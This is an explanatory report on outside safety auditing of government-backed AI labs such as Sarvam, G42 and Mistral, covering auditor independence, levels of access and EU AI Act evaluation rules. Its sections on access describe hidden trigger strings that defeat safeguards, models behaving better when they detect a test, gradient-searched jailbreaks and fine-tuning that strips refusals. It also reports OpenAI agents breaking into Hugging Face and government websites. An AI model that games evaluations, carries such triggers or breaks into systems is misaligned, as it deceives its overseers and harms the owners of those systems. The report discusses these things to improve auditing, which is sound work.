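# Third-Party Safety Auditing of Regional and Sovereign AI Labs

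## What sovereign AI labs are and what auditing them means

A sovereign AI lab develops AI models with support from a government that wants the country to have models of its own. The government may fund the lab, supply it with computing power or favour it when buying AI. The term excludes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the few other companies at the frontier. In a third-party audit, someone who is neither the developer nor its customer examines a model or its developer against stated criteria. Company accounts, organic food and children's toys all go through some version of this, but AI models rarely do. The outsiders who examine AI models have worked mainly on the frontier companies' products.

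Governments want domestic labs partly because they fear losing access to foreign ones. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models. Indian developers and think tanks responded with calls for independent infrastructure, according to *AI for India* (2026), an article in IIT Madras's science magazine Shaastra. Other governments want models that handle their languages well, or an industry that earns money at home. There is no agreement on how much independence "sovereign" requires. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026) contrasts a hard version, in which every component is domestic, with a soft one, in which a government keeps some control over the things it depends on. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) treats sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies. An auditor can ask what the state gives a particular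 developer without settling that debate.

### What three governments supply

Sarvam, a company in Bengaluru, is the clearest example of a sovereign AI lab. India's government chose it as one of 12 organisations to build Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, and granted it money and computing power worth 2.47 billion rupees. The figure comes from *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a promotional publication by the government's Press Information Bureau. The state is also a customer. The authority that runs Aadhaar, India's national identity system, works with Sarvam on voice services and fraud alerts in ten languages, and the governments of Odisha and Tamil Nadu are planning data centres with the company. At a summit in February 2026, the minister Amit Shah praised Sarvam as an example of why the future belongs to India.

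In the United Arab Emirates, the state is even more closely involved. G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, has invested in it. MBZUAI is a graduate university for AI that the Abu Dhabi government founded in 2019. G42 and MBZUAI have worked together on models including Jais, which they built for Arabic. State support comes more through ownership, public money and political standing than through grants that companies have to win.

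Mistral, a Paris start-up, counts as a sovereign lab because of who buys from it and why, though its funding is largely private. Asplund's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* reports a $2 billion funding round, led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, at a valuation of $13.8 billion. *Mistral targeting European sovereign AI*, a note from the investment-research firm Sacra, lists work with the French military and a 2025 agreement to use Mistral's models in Luxembourg's public administration. It also mentions a joint venture to build an AI campus in France, whose partners include Bpifrance, the French public investment bank.

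Stricter criteria might exclude some of this. The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists only sovereign AI projects with a documented government commitment, a material contribution and an explicit sovereign aim. It leaves out "strategic partnerships" announced without a material contribution, and routine purchases of commercial AI services. Luxembourg's agreement might well fail these criteria, while the campus has a better claim. Calling Mistral a sovereign lab therefore means accepting that a government can sustain a developer by preferring it as a supplier. This support also gives the government some leverage, since a customer can write a safety test into a contract.

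### Evaluations, red teams, certificates and audits

People use several words loosely for what outsiders do to a model. An evaluation measures how the model behaves. For example, a tester might ask it a thousand questions in Tamil about voting rights and count the wrong answers. Software can do most of this work. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes automated evaluations in which no person judges the individual answers and another language model often scores them. A red-team exercise is less structured. Skilled people try to make the model misbehave by any means they can think of, and they have done well if they find a weakness nobody knew about.

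A government can't determine from either exercise alone whether the model is good enough. For example, if a red team extracts usable instructions for a fraud in three attempts out of ten, that result doesn't establish whether the model should pass.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets specified requirements. Because these requirements are fixed beforehand, an auditor can judge whether they are met. The subject of an audit may be a product or the way a company manages its work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes the company, with auditors examining its records, activities and claims as well as its technology. An audit may therefore include evaluations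 and red teaming. It may also lead to a certification, which is an outsider's formal statement that the product or company meets the requirements. A certificate covers only those requirements, so one for data security does not show whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

By this standard, audits of AI models are rare everywhere. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even frontier systems lack universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria, so much of what is called auditing is evaluation.

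### Who counts as a third party

ISO/IEC sort assessors by their interest in the result. First-party assessors include the product's provider, investors and promoters, and any outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control. Second-party assessors, such as buyers, government purchasing offices and regulators acting for consumers, have an interest in using the product. Third-party assessors are independent of the provider and have no interest in using the product.

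Writers on AI define third-party auditors differently. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, include ostensibly independent bodies that a company hires to audit it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes such a contractor as a second party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it an "external" auditor and reserves "third-party" for people the developer has not hired, including regulators and journalists.

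The label therefore carries little information, and Raji and colleagues look instead at the arrangements behind it. If the developer picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and faces few obligations afterwards, they argue, the audit may work no differently from one that the developer carries out alone. Four questions bring this out in any particular case:

1. Who chooses the auditor?
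2. Who pays?
3. Who sets the access?
4. Who controls publication?

The evidence that the first two matter comes from older kinds of inspection. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one, according to research that Raji and colleagues review. The most telling experiment was in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for a random half of 473 plants. Those plants had to use a randomly assigned auditor. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, and an independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a sample of their readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

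Under the old arrangement, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to do so, and the plants cut their emissions in response.

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effect of the central pool from that of random assignment or the repeat visits, so this trial, which Raji and colleagues cite as evidence about payment, is evidence about the combined effect of all three. Pollution is also easier to audit, because it has a legal limit and a second laboratory can repeat the reading. No one can yet offer both for most questions about the safety of a language model.

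The American hiring-software company HireVue shows the risk of letting a company control access to its own audit and publication of the findings. Raji and colleagues recount that HireVue commissioned an audit, controlled the scope, announced the findings through its own publicity channels and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read them. The large AI developers keep similar powers. Brundage and colleagues describe contracts that developers and evaluators negotiate one by one and keep confidential, sometimes including the evaluator's name. Access also limits what even an honest auditor can find, and it can range from sending questions to a model to reading the company's files.

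### When the state funds, buys, regulates and tests

In other industries, when an auditor depends on the company it audits, the state usually steps in, with a regulator choosing the auditor or a central fund paying it. Raji and colleagues see significant benefits in both arrangements. But they depend on the regulator having no stake in the product. A sovereign lab's government may fund the lab and be its main customer as well as regulate it, and it may have told voters that the model is a national achievement.

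One office can hold several of these roles, as in South Korea. In August 2025 its science ministry selected five consortia to build national models and promised them a combined 200 billion won in support, including training data and the use of specialised chips. The ministry also planned to help spread the finished models through public services, according to The Korea Times. If the same ministry tested the models, a bad result would count against its own choice of developer. In ISO/IEC's terms, a government that invests in a lab or promotes it belongs with the first party, and one that buys from the lab belongs with the second. Answering any of the four questions with "the government" is therefore not enough without specifying which office is meant and whom it reports to.

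The state still has some advantages as a tester. The Aadhaar authority plans to run Sarvam's system inside its own secure infrastructure, so it could examine the system more closely than most outsiders could. It would also take much of the blame for false fraud alerts, so it has good reason to find out how often they occur, though weaker reasons to publish the results.

Outside funding would help, but the best-known proposals are designed for other developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that the frontier companies would pay into, so that assessors depend less on any single developer. A sovereign lab would benefit only if it or its government also contributed.

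### Whether models behind the frontier merit an auditor's time

A model can do harm in a public office even if it is much less capable than the world's leading models. For example, a false fraud alert in an identity system can delay a person's dealings with the state, and a weaker model may well raise more false alerts.

Language is another reason. Shaastra reports that a user asked a model for the recipe for a dish that the Ho people of Jharkhand make from flowers they call hari ba. The model took the name for a misspelling and gave instructions for a vegetable stir-fry. The same mistake in a question about a medicine would be serious, and a tester working in English is unlikely to find it. Mohammed Safi Ur Rahman Khan, at the research group AI4Bharat, studies whether people with less schooling, who phrase their questions differently, get equally good answers.

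Mistral and other sovereign labs publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download, and they cannot recall copies that others have made. Other governments build on these weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* found that 23 of 50 sovereign model projects disclosed starting from an existing open model. Mistral's models accounted for 7 of the 36 uses that those projects disclosed. A flaw that an auditor misses in a Mistral model could therefore end up in another country's public services.

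One argument against all this is that there are too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people on the safety of frontier AI. METR, a leading American non-profit, had between 21 and 50 staff, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had just over 100 technical staff. On this argument, so small a workforce should concentrate on the newest and most capable models, where the danger is greatest and least understood. Lessons from those models can later inform tests of weaker ones. Recent events strengthen the argument. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) lists break-ins by autonomous OpenAI agents at the model-hosting company Hugging Face and at Australian government websites among the incidents behind the latest calls for oversight. Audits also cost money, and Brundage and colleagues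 worry that small companies without the capacity for even a light audit might give up on launching a product.

This seems right for the rarest skills. Someone who can judge whether a model would help to build a biological weapon should probably work on the strongest model available. But the people who could find faults in a Tamil benefits assistant are Tamil speakers and welfare officials, few of whom would otherwise be testing frontier models for weapons risks. Brundage and colleagues point out that tests that need no confidential information are much easier to scale up. Their plan concentrates on models whose weights stay private, so most of it does not apply to the open models that sovereign labs release. They also accept that a system with poor general scores can be dangerous in one area and may deserve an audit for that reason.

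Capability is only one way to rank the candidates. Raji and colleagues find that other fields with few inspectors choose their targets by risk or by complaints, both of which depend heavily on where a product is used. According to UK AISI's summary of its advice, France's national institute for AI evaluation recommends that evaluators with limited time and computing power first establish which decision a test will inform. An identity authority about to switch on automatic fraud alerts faces such a decision.

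## What an auditor can find at each level of access

If a state welfare office asks an outside auditor to check a Tamil benefits assistant before it goes live, what the auditor can find will depend partly on whether the developer provides a chat window, the model's weights or the company's records. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of these differences. It took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added "outside-the-box" for access to records. According to public information in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading private models had been given little more than black-box access.

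### Black-box access

With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. This is enough to run a benchmark, red-team by hand, or use software to search for harmful prompts by trial and error. It can reveal any fault that shows up in an answer, such as a wrong eligibility rule or usable advice on forging an income certificate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. The same queries work on models of any design and carry fewer risks for the developer than deeper access.

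The auditor can't examine the system's parts separately, though. If the assistant refuses to help with the forgery, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that blocks certain questions. The difference matters if another office installs the same model without the filter. Asking the assistant why it refused doesn't help much, because the reasons language models give for their decisions often don't match how they reached them. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

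The biggest limit is the number of possible inputs. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them and has to guess which ones matter.

### What 300 clean answers establish

If an auditor draws 300 prompts at random from the questions people will ask and none of the answers is harmful, the true failure rate could still be about 1 percent. If the rate is p, the chance that 300 independent prompts all pass is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 percent when p is just under 0.01. The auditor can therefore rule out only rates higher than that with 95 percent confidence. More generally, after n prompts without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. At a 1 percent failure rate, an assistant that answered 100,000 questions a day would give 1,000 harmful answers.

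India's constitution lists 22 languages, and a model may be much weaker in some than in others. The same assurance in each language takes 22 × 300, or 6,600, prompts. Spreading the original 300 across all 22 would leave about 14 per language, and no failures in 14 prompts is compatible with a failure rate as high as 19 percent. The 6,600 prompts give 95 percent confidence for each language separately. To be that confident about all 22 at once, a cautious auditor would want about 610 prompts per language, or roughly 13,400 in total.

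The scoring must also be accurate. If a model judge misses one harmful answer in five, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers after 300 clean results rises from 1 percent to 1.25 percent.

All of this assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble what users will send. An auditor learns little more from 300 rewordings of one question than from asking it once. People who want to break the assistant keep trying, and when something works they reuse it and tell others, so their prompts aren't a random sample either. If random attempts succeed 1 percent of the time, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

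A model could have safeguards that always fail when a prompt contains a particular string of characters that no ordinary user would ever type. Its failure rate would be zero on ordinary questions and 100 percent for an attacker who knows the string. An auditor sending random prompts would almost certainly never find it. Casper and colleagues write that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system.

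An auditor's sample of a model's behaviour may also be unrepresentative, because a model that detects a test may behave better during it than in use. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, a safety lab that studies deception in models, lists this "evaluation awareness" among the weaknesses of tests on finished models.

### Partial access

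Some developers also share the model's output probabilities, which are easy to provide and show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose the assistant correctly tells a widow that she qualifies for a pension, but had put a 40 percent probability on "not". A black-box tester would mark the answer as right without seeing how close the model came to giving the wrong one. The probabilities also help software to attack the model, because it can detect when a change of wording makes a forbidden answer more likely, even if the model doesn't yet give that answer.

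A version without safeguards lets the auditor test the model and its filters separately. If the bare model explains in detail how to carry out a forgery, only the filter is keeping that answer from users, and the auditor should try to bypass it next.

Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, tests how easily a model's safety training can be undone. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but it can still retain the knowledge needed to answer them. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid this training. An auditor who does the same learns what someone who stole the weights, or a customer with fine-tuning rights, could get out of the model. The weights can stay with the company during this test, as they did when OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 on its own servers.

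In principle, a developer could extend this arrangement to let auditors run any analysis on the weights without being able to copy them, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. Such a system is hard to build because some harmless-looking outputs would let an outsider reconstruct the weights, and someone would have to settle disputes over which requests are safe. Without such access, the auditor sees only what the developer chooses to reveal, and often has to trust that the version supplied for testing is the one the public uses.

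### White-box access

An auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change to any part of an input would move the model towards a forbidden answer. Software can use these calculations, called gradients, to search for inputs that produce such an answer instead of guessing. The method works best on images. Text is harder because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but researchers have found ways round this. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish. The strange string in the earlier example is one such prompt, and a human tester would be very unlikely to think of it.

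Attackers can use the same methods. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both long superseded, came from people who developed them on an open model and then tried them on the closed one.

White-box access also lets the auditor look for evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that panders to its users' politics. A black-box tester can compare the answers given to conservatives and liberals, and can keep collecting examples indefinitely. A white-box auditor can train a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the difference and so can't pander to it. The classifier might just be a poor one, and Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models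 is an unsolved problem.

The case for white-box access is strongest when an auditor is looking for rare or deliberately provoked failures. A welfare office that wants to know how often the assistant misstates the pension age needs a good set of Tamil questions, and gradients won't help much. An auditor also can't learn from the weights who has been using the model or how the company handled complaints.

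### Access to records

An auditor with access to the company's records can search the training data for harmful content. Researchers have found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse, in widely used datasets where others had overlooked it. The data can also show whether a model had already seen the questions in a benchmark, in which case a high score means little. Other records save time. The company's own test results show what it has not tested, and its training code can save weeks of work in setting up a fine-tuning experiment. If the people who rated the model's answers during training all came from one city, the auditor has a good idea of which biases to look for.

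An auditor can also use records to examine risks that depend on the company's procedures. Apollo Research mentions whether the company monitors every use of a model and how staff respond to alarming behaviour. Outsiders have often tested only the final version, shortly before release. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents happened much earlier in development, so no test of a final version could have caught it.

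METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are an example of this access. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers had a version with five passages that the public did not see, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such access can change the conclusion. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, which it could not have done by questioning the model alone.

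However, documents can be wrong or selective, and an auditor who has only documents, no matter how many, can't prompt the model or test anything else. Access to records therefore supplements the other kinds of access.

### What open weights change

When a lab publishes its weights, anyone with the skill and the hardware can do white-box work on the model without asking permission. The lab doesn't choose the auditor, set the scope or see the report in advance. Many sovereign labs publish their weights, so they already allow independent white-box work, which frontier companies rarely allow.

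Labs that release a model's weights usually don't publish its training data, logs of how people have used it, or evidence about the lab's security. A few publish more than the weights, as MBZUAI did with the training data and code of its model K2 Think. An outsider can see unpublished material only with the lab's cooperation or a legal right to demand the material, which the European Union's AI Act gives to regulators in some cases.

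The hosted product may also differ from the download. A company that hosts its model as a service can add filters and hidden instructions, and can switch to a newer version overnight. OpenAI warns users of its open-weight models that they may need extra safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. The download may therefore be less safe than the hosted service, so test results for one may not hold for the other. A government that runs a model on its own servers, as the Aadhaar authority plans to do with Sarvam's, has a third version with its own filters, and its auditor should test that version.

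Open weights also change which attacks are realistic. OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune an open model to remove its refusals, and that the company could not then add protections. A fine-tuning test of an open model therefore shows what anyone can do on the day of release, whereas the same test of a closed model shows what might happen if the weights were stolen. A high refusal rate in a chat window is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do with an open model.

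### What Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders in late 2026

The frontier companies keep their weights private, and in late 2026 two of them began letting outsiders work inside their offices. Casper and colleagues had suggested something similar, pointing to the inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as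 customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that Anthropic doesn't pay METR and that METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees.

These terms are generous, but the public still sees little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning as they could with a test of an open model. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the arrangement that access matters,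 but so do the evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI gives auditors narrower access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can sample intermediate versions of the model and read the monitoring records. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Goodfire will analyse the models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like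 contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning and answers. They can also read some of OpenAI's internal tests and safety documents. OpenAI approves the individual staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. It covers the computing costs but pays Transluce no fee. Transluce may not publish results about unreleased models, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

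Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce writes that its pilot is not comparable to that. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

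### The level of assurance a small lab could afford

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can vouch mainly for a particular system. This was the highest level anyone had reached in practice as of January 2026, and they recommend it as the baseline for every frontier developer, defined as one whose models are at most a year behind the best. AAL-2, which they want the most advanced developers to reach soon, requires the auditor to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole company.

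At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the two highest levels, auditors rely even less on trust and examine the full range of the company's systems and procedures. At AAL-4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues consider neither level feasible yet. METR's work inside Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, although its November assessment covered only one kind of risk.

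An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. Open weights make this a little easier because a downloaded file doesn't change after the test.

AAL-2 is probably out of reach for most sovereign labs. Apollo Research's pilot will take two person-years of specialist work, and it covers only one family of risks at one company. A lab would also need secure equipment for visiting auditors and staff with time to answer their questions. And it can't count on free auditors. METR and Transluce don't charge the companies they examine, but the donors and governments that pay their salaries have reason to care most about the strongest models.

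Something like AAL-1 is much more realistic for a lab with open weights, because outsiders can do the technical testing without its help. The lab would mainly have to supply a description of its training data and filters, its own test results, an account of its security, and written answers to a few dozen questions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, and those requirements could include these documents. The language tests are feasible too. Checking 6,600 answers at two minutes each would take 220 hours, or less than six weeks of full-time work for one person, though covering all 22 languages would probably require several people.

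## Mistral and the European Union's rules on outside evaluators

Under European Union law, a developer may have to find an outside evaluator for its model, or the European Commission may run its own evaluation and appoint experts to carry it out. The developer's obligation comes from a code of practice that Mistral has signed, which requires this only for the most capable models. It is unclear from public information whether any of Mistral's models qualify.

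### From computing power to an outside evaluator

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities and poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The count includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data as well as the main training run. A developer that crosses the threshold, or knows that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its benchmark scores or the number of businesses that use it.

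The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by deliberately attacking it. The developer must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The AI Act doesn't require an outsider to do any of this. Its preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", so a developer could do all the testing itself.

The requirement for an outsider comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the rest have to show it some other way. Its chapter on safety and security, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, applies only to systemic-risk models. A signatory must assess at least four risks before release:

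- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- humans losing control of the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large groups or of powerful decision-makers

For each one, qualified independent evaluators must test the model in addition to the developer's own staff, unless one of two exceptions applies.

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter came out, or have passed a full risk assessment that the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, has received. The developer must also know the reference model well, which is presumed if the developer built it. The new model may score at most marginally higher than the reference model on tests of general ability or of the particular risk, and the developer must know of no other difference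 that would make it materially more dangerous. This spares a lab from paying for a new outside evaluation each time it releases a smaller or cheaper version of a model it has already assessed.

The second exception is for a developer that looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The developer has to start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a great deal to sovereign labs because there are so few specialist evaluators. A lab could publish a call, attract no interest in four weeks, and release its model without an outside evaluation. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for support or resources, but the chapter doesn't guarantee them any.

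The four risks don't include a wrong answer about a pension. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Once the rules apply, developers of most high-risk systems will assess themselves.

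### What the evaluator can see and who sees the results

The Code's terms on access are generous as written. Outside evaluators should have "adequate" access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal activity, its gradients, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get relevant training data and earlier test results. These terms would amount to white-box access with some access to records, although "adequate" and "where appropriate" leave the developer much room to negotiate. The chapter treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluator's test prompts without permission, which makes it harder to prepare the model for the test.

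Different rules apply after release. The developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to that version's reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing these evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow basic rules of conduct. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. A university group that no lab would hire could benefit from these rules. Publishing the weights for download counts as access, so an open-weight lab may already meet much of the requirement.

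The developer still chooses the evaluator. The chapter defines "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but it doesn't prohibit fees or specify how large a fee creates dependence. A firm that earned half its income from one lab would be hard to call independent, while a firm that earned 1 percent might qualify. This leaves unsolved much of the problem that Duflo and colleagues studied in Gujarat, where the plants chose and paid their own auditors.

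The AI Office receives far more than the public does. By the time a model goes on the market, the developer must give the Office a full report, redacted only where national security laws require it. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit most of the report up to 15 business days later. The report includes test results, at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by outside evaluators, who keep control over publishing their work. If no outside evaluator took part, the developer must explain which exception applied.

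The public gets a summary without commercially sensitive details, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer doesn't have to publish a summary for a similarly safe model. If a lab's website shows no evaluation, readers therefore can't tell whether nobody outside the lab tested the model or the lab decided that publication wasn't necessary.

### The Commission's own powers

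The Commission doesn't have to rely on an evaluator the developer chose. It has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 and exercises them through the AI Office. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a piece for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, matches these powers to four articles of the Act.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
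|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Requests to more than 30 developers |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and obtain access to it | None found |
| 93 | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None found |
| 101 | Fine the developer | None found |

The fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

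Article 92 allows something close to compulsory third-party evaluation. The AI Office can use it when documents don't show whether a developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, who must be independent of every AI developer. It can request access through the model's usual interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The developer doesn't choose the evaluator and can be fined for refusing access. The Act doesn't require the Commission to publish the experts' findings.

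The Commission is also more independent of Mistral than the French government is, since it has no stake in the company's planned campus and doesn't buy models for the French army. But it wants Europe to have strong AI companies, so it has some interest in Mistral's success.

The European Commission has so far preferred dialogue with developers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases where these aren't enough. The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about the duties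 that apply only to them.

The Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients and describes two sets of questions, one about safety and the other about copyright and transparency. No public list of recipients turned up, so it isn't clear whether Mistral was among them.

The Commission has talked about going further. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents, which involved OpenAI's agents. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, had complained that the EU learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from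 a company blog post.

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100. The Office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise on model testing (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). With so few people, the Office is likely to start with the companies whose agents have broken into other people's systems, so Mistral seems unlikely to face a compulsory evaluation for now.

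The AI Omnibus amendments don't seem to have changed any of this. Help Net Security and 高 report later dates for high-risk systems and a ban, from 2 December 2026, on systems that produce non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. Neither mentions a change to the 10^25 threshold or the four articles.

### Whether Mistral has a systemic-risk model

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Mistral among the signatories of the Code. Signing has little practical effect on outside evaluation unless Mistral has a systemic-risk model. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. Mistral's two latest flagships came out later, so they do not get this extra time.

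Mistral labels Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, a "General Purpose AI Model" on its legal pages, with no mention of systemic risk. An outsider can partly check this with a standard approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of one. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about four more. Only active parameters count, because both flagships use just a fraction of their parameters for each token.

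The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3* reports that the model has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. At that size, training would reach 10^25 operations after about 41 trillion tokens. That would be a lot of text but not an impossible amount, since Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. Mistral's label is plausible, but nobody outside the company can confirm it without a token count.

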